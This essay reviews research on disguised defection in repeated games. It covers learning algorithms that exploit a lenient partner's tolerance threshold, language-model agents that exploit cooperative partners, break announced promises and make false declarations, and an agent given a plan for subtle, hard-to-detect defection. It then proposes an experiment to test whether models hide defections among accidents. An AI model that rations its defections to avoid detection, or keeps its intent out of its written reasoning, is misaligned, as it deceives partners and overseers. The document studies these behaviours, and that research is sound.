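An engineer who sets a tolerance has to assume that somebody will find the limit and cheat just inside it. A learning algorithm can arrive at the same behaviour by trying moves and repeating the ones that earned more, without any notion of accidents, excuses or its partner's beliefs. If it settles on defecting exactly as often as its partner tolerates, those defections still count as disguised.

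Whether a learning algorithm finds the exploit depends partly on its partner's rule, since some rules leave nothing to gain. The algorithm also needs enough memory to track how much more defection its partner will tolerate, and it has to try the right pattern of moves at some point while exploring.

### A partner who allows one defection in ten rounds

Suppose Ben defects whenever he has seen two or more defections in the previous ten rounds, and otherwise cooperates. Ann is a learning program, and for now nobody makes errors. If she defects once every ten rounds, Ben never retaliates. She saves c each time, so she earns an extra c/10 per round, or 2.1 instead of 2 with b = 3 and c = 1. Here is how that compares with other intervals:

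| Ann defects | Ann's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Every round | 0 |
| Every second round | −0.50 |
| Every fifth round | −0.80 |
| Every seventh round | 0.86 |
| Every ninth round | 1.78 |
| Every tenth round | 2.10 |
| Every twentieth round | 2.05 |
| Never | 2.00 |

Defecting slightly too often leaves Ann worse off than playing honestly. If she defects every ninth round, each defection brings one round of retaliation, in which she loses three times what she gained.

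A program that chooses its move from the last round alone, without randomising, can't carry out the best plan. While Ben cooperates, the program can only base its move on whether it cooperated or defected in the last round. If its rule is to cooperate after mutual cooperation, it never defects again, and if its rule is to defect, it defects twice within three rounds and Ben retaliates. The most it can earn in the long run is therefore 2. Randomising adds only roughly 0.002 per round at best. A program that defects after mutual cooperation with a small fixed probability will sometimes defect twice in quick succession, so it does best with a probability of about 0.5%.

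A program that tracks when it last defected avoids this difficulty. It defects if it has cooperated for the previous nine rounds, and otherwise cooperates.

If 5% of Ann's cooperative moves look like defections to both players, these accidents use up the same allowance. When Ann defects on purpose with a clean record, there is a 37% chance that at least one accident follows within nine rounds. Ben then retaliates until the older defection drops out of his ten-round window. On average, Ann gains 1 point from the deliberate defection but loses about 1.6 rounds of Ben's cooperation, worth 4.9 points, so she does better to leave the whole allowance for accidents. If she values future rounds as much as the current one, deliberate defection benefits her only when the accident rate is below about 0.8%.

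If Ben tolerated two defections in ten rounds instead of one, a good learner would use one and keep the other in reserve. At the same 5% accident rate, and assuming she is honest afterwards, Ann loses about 0.7 points in expected retaliation for a deliberate defection on a clean record, which is less than she gains. For a second defection in the next round, she loses 4.2. A learner can arrive at this behavior just by comparing payoffs, though an observer might see it as careful planning to avoid suspicion.

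### Reaching the plan by trial and error

Much of the evidence on this question comes from Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation and a move. The number is an estimate of the total discounted payoff from making that move now and the best known moves afterwards. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry for the move it has just made:

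new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation),

where α sets how fast it learns. It usually chooses the move with the highest estimate. With some probability ε it picks a move at random instead, and ε shrinks as training goes on.

In theory, this finds the best plan against Ben. His behaviour depends only on how long ago he saw Ann's last two defections, which gives 56 situations. If she keeps trying both moves in every situation and adjusts her estimates in small enough steps, the estimates end up correct.

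Ann's early experiments can lead her away from the plan. *Learning through Probing* (2018) trained Q-learners against tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies, starting them on purely random moves and gradually reducing the random share to 10%. If Ann began like this, she would defect in half of all rounds, and Ben would see fewer than two defections in ten rounds only about 1% of the time. Ben would retaliate almost whatever she did, and when he is defecting anyway, each defection earns her 1 more than cooperating would. Cutting back a little wouldn't help, since defecting every fifth round earns less than defecting every round.

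A learner that stops experimenting too soon could get stuck in mutual defection. One that starts by cooperating steadily and occasionally tries defecting is much more likely to discover that occasional defection raises its payoff.

### When selection does the learning

When a forgiving partner keeps no record, an exploiter has no allowance to track, so evolution can find the exploit without any memory. In one artificial-life simulation, tit-for-tat players could evolve individual noise in addition to the noise in their environment. Individual noise that worked like forgiveness offset the environmental noise. But excessive forgiveness led to the evolution of exploitative noise, which badly harmed the population once it was widespread.

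That is roughly what one would expect from the limit on generosity. The defections were also about as well disguised as they could be, because chance produced each one and selection adjusted only how often they happened. Only their frequency could have given a player away.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents. Most of the training imitated evolution. By default, it ran for 500 generations, and in each one 40 candidates played the opponents, the best ten survived, and altered copies of those ten filled the remaining places.

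Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with a 5% chance that each move would flip. DBS, the program that Au and Nau wrote to tell accidental moves from intentional ones, came first. Two strategies trained under noise, a small neural network and a finite state machine, came next. The finite state machine switches between 16 internal states depending on the partner's last move. The table compares these two with versions trained without noise.

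| | Points per round | Opponents it outscored, out of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| DBS | 2.57 | 103 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 2.53 | 75 |
| State machine, trained with noise | 2.52 | 89 |
| Neural network, trained without noise | 2.41 | 138 |
| State machine, trained without noise | 2.38 | 103 |

Training with noise produced strategies that outscored fewer of their partners but earned more. Harper and colleagues examined how the top three behaved without noise and found that none ever defected first. These strategies did not probe for leniency as TESTER and TRANQUILIZER had in Axelrod's tournament, although the neural network's inputs included the round number and how many times each side had defected.

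The mix of opponents probably explains this. Harper and colleagues suggest that training did not produce extortionate strategies because several opponents retaliate harshly. With Axelrod's payoffs and no noise, defecting against a partner who never forgives loses about 2 points in every later round. Discovering that a partner plays tit-for-two-tats gains about 1 point per round. Probing with a defection therefore raises the total score only if such lenient partners are about twice as common as unforgiving ones. It also loses a little against tit-for-tat players.

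A strategy that never deliberately defects first can still exploit a lenient partner when there is noise, because its accidental defections show whether the partner retaliates. In a 200-round game with 5% noise, a player who always means to cooperate defects by mistake about ten times.

One of Harper and colleagues' trained strategies uses only the last round and reacts in exactly this way. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and never cooperates after it defected and its partner cooperated. Without noise, it would always cooperate with a partner who always cooperates. With 5% noise, its probabilities imply that it would defect against the same partner in about 56% of rounds, because once a mistake goes unpunished, it keeps defecting until noise flips one of its moves or its partner's. These defections aren't disguised, since long runs of them look nothing like accidents. The strategy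 did well without noise but was not among the top 15 with it.

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes the trained strategies as having cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. The original paper specifies that the weaker strategies they exploited were those that tried to defect. The top strategies did not exploit opponents that always cooperated, at least without noise.

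Glynatsi and colleagues analysed 195 strategies in a much larger set of tournaments, including about 1,150 with noise of up to 10%. In these noisy tournaments, strategies that went back to cooperating after an unanswered defection tended to finish slightly lower (a rank correlation of 0.23), which suggests some benefit from continuing to defect. However, this is only a correlation across strategies that differ in many other ways, and winners of noisy tournaments were less consistent about continuing to defect than winners of tournaments without noise.

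### Learning against one partner

A strategy trained for a tournament has to do well on average across all its opponents. Disguised defection is more likely to benefit a learner that faces the same partner throughout and can adapt to that partner.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this in a game called Coins. Two players move around a small grid and pick up coins of two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A neural network learned to play against a partner with a fixed strategy. The network learned to take both colours when the partner took only its own coins and never retaliated, but it learned to leave the partner's coins alone when the partner punished it.

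The punishing partner estimates how much the other player gains from each defection and keeps a running total. When the total passes a threshold T, the partner stops cooperating until the other player loses more than it gained, then resumes cooperating and resets the total to zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that raising T makes the rule more robust to errors in these estimates but weakens the other player's incentive to cooperate.

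A learner could keep its total just under T and never be punished for what it had taken. But unlike Ben's count, the total doesn't fall just because time passes, so the learner could take this amount only once, which comes to very little per round over a long game. The experiment shows that a learner readily exploits a partner who never punishes, where no disguise is needed. It is weaker evidence about small gains below a threshold, which would barely show in average scores.

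Lerer and Peysakhovich's results also show why a partner needs some tolerance even in a game without added noise. They tried a stricter rule that stopped cooperating for good after any move that differed from its own cooperative strategy. Two copies of the strict rule earned an average of 2 points each, compared with 63 for two copies of the tolerant one. Learned strategies are imprecise, so harmless differences in how the copies cooperated looked like defections.

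### Sellers who learn to punish bad luck

When both sides learn at the same time, the partner's tolerance is also learned. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learners, which were not instructed to collude, into a market like Green and Porter's, where a low price can result from either weak demand or overproduction by a rival. Each seller could choose one of 15 output levels. Demand was high or low with equal chance in every period, and each seller saw only the last price.

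The algorithms learned to restrict output anyway, and their profits rose about 76% of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, compared with 90% when demand was steady. Part of the difference comes from the fluctuating demand itself, but Calvano and colleagues attribute about nine percentage points to the sellers' inability to see each other's output.

On average, the sellers learned to produce more after a low price, whatever the cause, so weak demand set off price wars just as overproduction did. As in Green and Porter's cartel, this rule stops a seller from overproducing and blaming the low price on weak demand, but the algorithms did not need to understand that to learn it.

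Their price wars ended in an unusual way because a seller who remembers only the last price can't count how many periods a war has lasted. Instead, each seller produced more when the price was lower. After the first sharp response the price recovered slightly, so the sellers responded less sharply in the next period, and this continued until both were back at their usual output.

This rule leaves less room for disguise than a tolerance threshold does, because even a small fall in the price gets some response. But with larger shocks, the average rule was almost flat over a range of relatively high prices. A seller who overproduced slightly would face hardly any retaliation if demand happened to be high enough to keep the price in that range. The profit gain was still 72%, and Calvano and colleagues do not report that either seller learned to exploit this. The rule is an average over 1,000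 pairs, so individual sellers may have reacted more sharply or not at all.

Algorithms can also learn to punish partners who have a good reason for their actions. In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, pricing algorithms see each other's past prices and learn whether demand is high or low before each decision. When they are moderately patient, both sellers charge less when demand is high, because undercutting is most tempting then. If only one seller can see demand, the other treats its low prices as defections, which sets off price wars and leaves prices low all the time. Because the uninformed seller punishes even justified price cuts, the informed one could hardly have passed off a real defection as a response to demand.

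### Profitable deviations that nobody tried

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested how well learners protect themselves against exploitation by calculating what the best possible deviation would earn. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners to set prices in a simulated market without noise. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, which gives 225 possible situations. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

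Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the usual test. They stopped the learning, forced one seller to undercut the other for one period, and then let both follow their rules again. The rival cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within a few periods. Undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that the sellers deterred each other.

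A deviation can also last more than one period. With the rival's rule frozen, each seller faces a fixed set of situations with known consequences. Dynamic programming can then find the most profitable plan by computing the best move in every situation from the value of the situations that follow. This plan would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response.

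Two further tests cast doubt on whether the price cuts were punishments. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it had after an undercut. They also matched the sellers with a scripted partner that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut this partner and set off its permanent punishment, yet they did not take the large gain available against their own partner.

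The reason is that the algorithms stop experimenting. A seller's estimates are accurate only for situations it has visited often, and it leaves the usual prices less and less as the random share of its moves shrinks. At the rate of decline that Calvano and colleagues used for their main results, a move has a 1.8% chance of being random after a million periods and a 0.03% chance after two million. After the first million periods, a seller makes only about 4,600 more experiments. In a market with 225 situations and 15 prices, its table of estimates has 3,375 entries, and most of those experiments start from the same few situations.

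The seller experiments far more early on, but those experiments measure payoffs against a rival that is also still choosing largely at random. By the time the rival has settled on an exploitable rule, the seller has almost stopped experimenting. The best deviation can also require several moves in a row, and the first may look unprofitable if the seller's estimates for the later ones are wrong. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices persisted because the sellers never tried the profitable deviations.

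Stopping the training at a preset point is not the whole explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs until their rules stopped changing, and the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average.

### Stronger learners and changing partners

Other kinds of learner might find a disguised defection that these sellers missed. The sellers in the audit used tables, so they couldn't apply what they learned about one situation to similar ones. A neural network can generalise from a few experiments, and a learner with a copy of its partner's rule can practise against it as often as it likes without losing money. A language model could reason about the rule before making its first move. The 17.5% is what a learner that searches better could gain against a frozen rule, although no learner in the experiment gained it.

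The sellers could see each other's prices exactly, so the deviation could not have been disguised as an accident. The gain came from badly learned reactions rather than from deliberate tolerance. The audit did not cover the noisy market. Calvano and colleagues tested their sellers there by forcing one of them to overproduce once, so it is unknown whether the price wars would also have deterred the best plan a seller could have followed.

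A partner who keeps learning is harder to exploit for long than one with a fixed rule, which stays the same however long the exploitation lasts. If Ann starts to take more, Ben earns less from cooperating, lowers his estimate of what cooperating is worth, and may stop. In the audit, each seller's rule worked only with the partner it had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched the frozen sellers with new partners, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices. In earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, sellers who went on learning after a change of partner partly rebuilt their high prices, but this took tens of thousands of periods.

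Some algorithms account for how their own moves will change what their partner learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) develops one of these and explains why reciprocity works well for them. Tit-for-tat gives a self-interested partner a reason to learn to cooperate, while unconditional cooperation gives it a reason to learn to defect.

Forgiveness makes it harder to learn from experience that defecting lowers one's payoff. In the earlier example of generous tit-for-tat with a 10% accident rate, Ann loses 0.08 each time she defects if Ben forgives half of defections. She will cooperate if she can calculate this loss, but if she learns by trial, she has to detect it among payoffs that vary by far more from round to round. She would need to try each move about 1,300 times before the difference in her average payoffs was twice its standard error. If Ben forgave only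 a quarter of defections, she would lose 0.62 each time, and about 22 tries of each move would be enough.

A rule can therefore be generous enough to satisfy the formula and still leave a learner defecting for a long time before it discovers that defecting doesn't raise its payoff. If Ben forgives slightly too much, the gain from defecting is just as hard to detect, and a learner that started out cooperating may never find it.

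## What language-model agents have been seen to do

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can reason from the start that a partner who forgives accidents will also forgive a few deliberate defections. In experiments, models have forgiven partners, exploited them, broken promises and carried out other people's plans for subtle defection. The experiments mostly tested these behaviours one at a time and without noise, and none showed a model passing off its own defection as an accident.

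### How forgiving models are

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models from OpenAI and Google played mostly against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the last tournament. Before each move, a prompt gave the model the payoffs (Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0), the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a short explanation for each.

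Claude was the most forgiving. It tended to resume cooperating after a partner exploited it and after it exploited a partner. Gemini took advantage of cooperative partners and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile opponents, where they did very badly.

This ranking gives no tolerance threshold for any model. The tournaments also had no accidents. Payne and Alloui-Cros use "noise" to mean a player that moves at random, and all other players' moves were carried out as chosen. The matches were short, averaging about nine rounds when the chance of ending was 10% per round. At an accident rate of 5%, an honest partner would have had fewer than one accident every two matches on average, so a model would have had very little evidence to judge by.

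One of Gemini's explanations shows how a model can misread an opponent's record even without noise. Explaining its fourth move against generous tit-for-tat, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and said it defected because it expected more defection. Generous tit-for-tat never defects first, so Gemini must have defected in the first two rounds and then treated the retaliation as hostility.

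An older experiment came closer to measuring a threshold. In 2024, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some more often than others. According to a summary by Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 changed their behaviour sharply when the opponent's defection rate crossed 30%. (The summary has them becoming forgiving above that rate, which is probably a slip for below it.)

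If a model kept cooperating as long as its partner defected in less than 30% of rounds, a partner who defected in 29% would earn 3.58 points per round with Axelrod's payoffs, compared with 3 from steady cooperation, and the model would earn 2.13. But the experiment used random opponents, so it doesn't show how long a model would tolerate a partner who deliberately stayed just under the threshold.

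### Strategies that models write in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) added noise in a study of strategies that models wrote before playing. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles, and a model from the same company turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, every move had a 10% chance of flipping.

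Without noise, the cooperative strategies were fairly hard to exploit. In all 12 combinations of model and prompt style, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative ones (1.08 to 2.82 points per round) than cooperative strategies earned against each other (2.57 to 3.00). These figures are averages over 25 strategies, some of which may still have been easy to exploit.

Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated populations of 12 players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and picked a random strategy of that kind for each match. High-scoring attitudes spread until only one remained. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won, averaged over the 12 combinations.

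| Starting population | Without noise | With 10% noise | If scores had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 13% | 29% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 42% | 65% | 67% |

Noise helped the aggressive strategies in every combination and from both starting points. Selection worked strongly against them without noise, but with noise they won almost as often as they would have by chance.

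These percentages can't distinguish between two possible reasons. Cooperative strategies may have kept retaliating against each other after accidents, which would have lowered their scores without any exploitation. Or they may have excused some of the aggressive strategies' defections as accidents. Even if they did, the models wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them.

### Exploiting a partner who never retaliates

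Models sometimes exploit a partner without any such request. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies, again with Axelrod's payoffs. The prompt included an instruction to choose the move that best served the model's long-run interest, the chance of another round (70%) and a list of the last ten rounds, but not the partner's strategy.

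Against a partner that always cooperated, the model's probability of defecting averaged 60% in the first ten rounds, 92% in the next ten and 98% in the last ten. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in all 23 remaining rounds.

The neural network that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained to collect coins similarly learned to defect against a partner that never punished it. The language model did so within a single game, without any training on that partner. Neither needed to disguise its defections, so we can't tell from these games whether the language model would have spaced them out against a partner that counted them.

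### Saying one thing and doing another

A disguised defector misleads others about what it meant to do, so evidence on how readily models act against their own statements is relevant. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once in groups of three to five. The prompt listed the actions that the model and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose its real action in private.

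On average, models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. This rate is less alarming than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them, and the prompt told the models to maximise their payoff.

Many of the broken promises harmed nobody. In one game the group needs only one volunteer, so if three players have said they will volunteer, one can withdraw without hurting the others. Models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt the group. The second figure is closer to a rate of defection. The game ended after this choice, so there was no later round in which other players could retaliate or the model could claim the deviation was an accident.

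In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which 20 copies of GPT-5-mini managed industries and armies for up to 40 turns and could attack their neighbours on a network. In the main runs, each copy could declare whom it would attack in the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the copies then did.

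The share of false declarations was 44% when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when it explicitly allowed it. Some of these may not have been lies in the ordinary sense, because Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch between declaration and action. An agent that declared an attack might have changed its plan after its own forces or its target's had changed.

Attacks after a declaration of peace made up only about 0.4–2% of declarations, and Bhandary and colleagues conclude that the agents avoided direct betrayal. I think their conclusion is too reassuring, because the percentage is a share of all declarations, including the many that threatened an attack. If only one declaration in ten promised peace, for instance, 2% of all declarations would mean that agents broke a fifth of their promises of peace.

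The agents also often named one target and attacked another. They did this after 17% of declarations when they had no permission to lie and after 34% when they had it. A neighbour who heard an agent threaten somebody else had reason to feel safe, so the attack could surprise its victim just as a broken promise of peace would.

In some runs, each agent could see how truthful its neighbours had been so far. Agents in these runs made false declarations about as often overall, but they less often attacked after promising peace. They may have avoided the lies that would damage their reputation most, although the truthfulness record counted other kinds of lies too.

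These false declarations differ from disguised defection because they misstate what the agent will do next, whereas a disguised defector misrepresents the cause of something its partner has already seen. The game also had no random failures that an agent could blame for an attack.

### Subtle defection on instruction

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) built software that designs uncooperative behaviour and makes an agent carry it out. Four agents share a resource, such as a fishery that collapses if they take too much. One of them follows a plan for what to say and how much to take in each turn. The plan is based on one of six behaviours, including greed, deception and threats.

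A model first writes several candidate plans. A second step discards those that break the rules of the game or don't fit the intended behaviour. The software then gives each remaining plan four scores between 0 and 1 and averages them:

(fidelity + payoff + difficulty of detection + persuasiveness) / 4.

Fidelity is how closely the plan matches the intended behaviour. The best plan goes into the agent's prompt, and the software revises the rest of the plan after every turn as the other agents respond.

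Difficulty of detection counts for only a quarter of the total score. A plan that scored 0 on it and 1 on the other three criteria would get 0.75 and beat a plan that scored 0.7 on all four. The score is also assigned before the game starts, so it may differ from how suspicious the other agents become.

When all four agents were cooperative copies of GPT-5-mini, the resource lasted the full 12 rounds in every run. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted six rounds on average and survived to the end in 20% of runs. With GPT-4.1-mini, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average and never survived to the end. The four Llama and Mistral models in the study often exhausted the resource even when every agent was cooperative, so the comparison is less informative for them. The resource collapsed fastest when the uncooperative agent was greedy or moved early to set the terms for the others, and lasted longer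 when it used deception.

These results show how much harm such an agent can do, but not that models adopt the behaviour unprompted, because Kulshreshtha and colleagues wrote it into the agent's instructions. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) likewise instructed the scheduling agent in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* to hold up a meeting by making excuses.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether a model, unprompted, defects more often when noise could hide the defection, and an initial search of the literature found no other study that does. This lack of testing is not evidence that models don't defect in this way.

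An experiment to settle the question could use the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a scripted partner and a 98% chance of another round, which gives games of 50 rounds on average. In 10% of rounds, picked in advance, the computer turns a cooperative choice into a defection and tells the model that it has done so. In half of the games, called covered games, the prompt says that the partner sees only the final moves. In the other half, called open games, it says that the partner also sees which moves the computer changed. Both prompts say that the partner keeps a record and will stop cooperating if it concludes that the model is defecting on purpose.

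The partner follows the same script in covered and open games. It retaliates only if the model has chosen to defect in at least three of the last ten rounds, and it ignores the computer's changes. The same series of choices therefore earns the model the same payoff in either game, and the games differ only in what the model believes its partner can see.

Ben has to guess which of Ann's defections were deliberate, but the experimenters can see every choice the model makes. They would first compare how often it chooses to defect in the two kinds of game. The early rounds matter most, because a model that learns how much defection the script tolerates has a reason to defect in both kinds.

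In games where noise can hide defection, a model might defect more simply because a partner who can't tell choices from accidents is likely to punish less reliably. More defections in these games would therefore not prove that the model is trying to disguise them. The timing of the defections can help show whether it is.

A model hiding deliberate defections among accidents would keep its total defections within the range that chance could produce. Over 50 rounds with a 10% accident rate, an honest player has five accidents on average, and a detection threshold three standard deviations above that average leaves room for about six more defections. That margin is about three at an accident rate of 2% and about eight at 20%. Experimenters could run the games at all three rates to see whether deliberate defections increase with the margin. They could also check whether the model deliberately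 defects less often just after an accident, when its record looks worst.

| Why the model defects | Covered compared with open games | When accidents are more common | Just after an accident in a covered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hiding among accidents | More defections | A few more, within what chance could explain | Fewer |
| It expects weaker punishment | More defections | More, with no reason to stay within that range | No change |
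| It has misunderstood the game | No difference | No difference | No change |

To make the result easier to interpret, the experimenters should randomly swap the labels of the two options, since some models in Ufeoshi and colleagues' apology study may have confused them. They should also include games in which defecting brings no gain over cooperating, because a model that defects just as often in those games can't be doing it for the gain.

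The experiment needn't be large. If a model defects in 2% of rounds in open games and 5% in covered ones, about 590 rounds of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This calculation assumes that rounds are independent, but a model's choices within a game depend on each other, so it would be safer to compare whole games and play about a hundred of each kind.

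A positive result would tell us more than a negative one, because a model that doesn't disguise defections as noise might have recognised the game as a test and cooperated for that reason, or might have failed to work out how much it could gain from the disguise. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners similarly failed to find their best available deviation. Experimenters could check the second explanation more easily, by asking the model in separate games to earn as much as possible without arousing suspicion. If the model rations its defections skilfully when asked but not unprompted, lack of ability doesn't explain the negative result.

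### What a model's reasoning can add

A record of choices doesn't show why a model made them, but the model's beliefs about its partner can help explain them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured these beliefs by cutting off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asking which of the five strategies its partner was using and what it would do next. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

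By the end of its reasoning, the model had identified an always-cooperating partner in 88% of cases. It usually reached this conclusion about 40% of the way through and chose its move only near the end. When it defected against this partner, it had generally predicted that the partner would keep cooperating.

The model correctly identified a tit-for-tat partner only 51% of the time, and its average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. As defections built up on both sides, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had found the right one earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

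The same move therefore came from a correct belief in one case and often from a mistake in the other. In the proposed experiment, a model might defect after concluding that its partner was hostile, which would suggest an error. It might also defect after writing that its partner would blame the defection on the computer, which would suggest disguise.

A model's defection may be strategic even if its written reasoning never mentions a strategy. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, on a scale from no awareness of the promise to strategic awareness. For most models, the majority of broken promises were rated low in awareness. They take this as a sign that the models were maximising their payoff without reflecting on the promise, but acknowledge that written reasoning can't reveal thoughts a model leaves out. Their prompt also asked for only brief reasoning,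 so the models had little opportunity to mention the promise.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found signs of such omissions. Their method estimates, from a model's internal activity, which words it is inclined to produce at each point. In 73.9% of rounds, "exploit" or a related word was among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the written reasoning.

This is weaker evidence of bad intent than it may seem, because a word has many chances to reach the top 20 during a long piece of reasoning. The word also doesn't show who is exploiting whom. In one game against tit-for-tat, for example, the model wrote that its partner might be trying to exploit it.

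Deception is hard to identify by comparing an agent's beliefs with its actions. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Werewolf, a game where players try to work out who belongs to a secret team. A separate program estimated each player's role, and the models' actions matched what those estimates implied only about 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues point out that a mismatch can be a mistake, a sensible response to something the program missed, or deliberate deception. They leave sorting these cases automatically to future work.

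Another approach infers an agent's strategy from its moves alone rather than its stated reasoning. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, from games played either without errors or with a 5% chance of error on each move. They then applied the best classifier to games between language models. Such a classifier has to allow for occasional deviations, because an honest tit-for-tat player with a 5% error rate makes at least one mistake in 40% of ten-round games. It would therefore probably also label a model as tit-for-tat if the model played that strategy but sometimes defected on purpose.

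Even an explicit statement of intent needs checking. A model that writes that its partner will blame the computer may have chosen its move for other reasons and then repeated what the prompt said about accidents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues deleted single sentences from a model's reasoning and measured how much its predictions for the rest of the text changed. Experimenters could delete the sentence about blaming the computer in the same way and see whether the model becomes less likely to defect. If it does, the excuse probably contributed to the choice. If it doesn't, the sentence may have been irrelevant, or the model may have expressed the same idea elsewhere or relied on it without writing it down.
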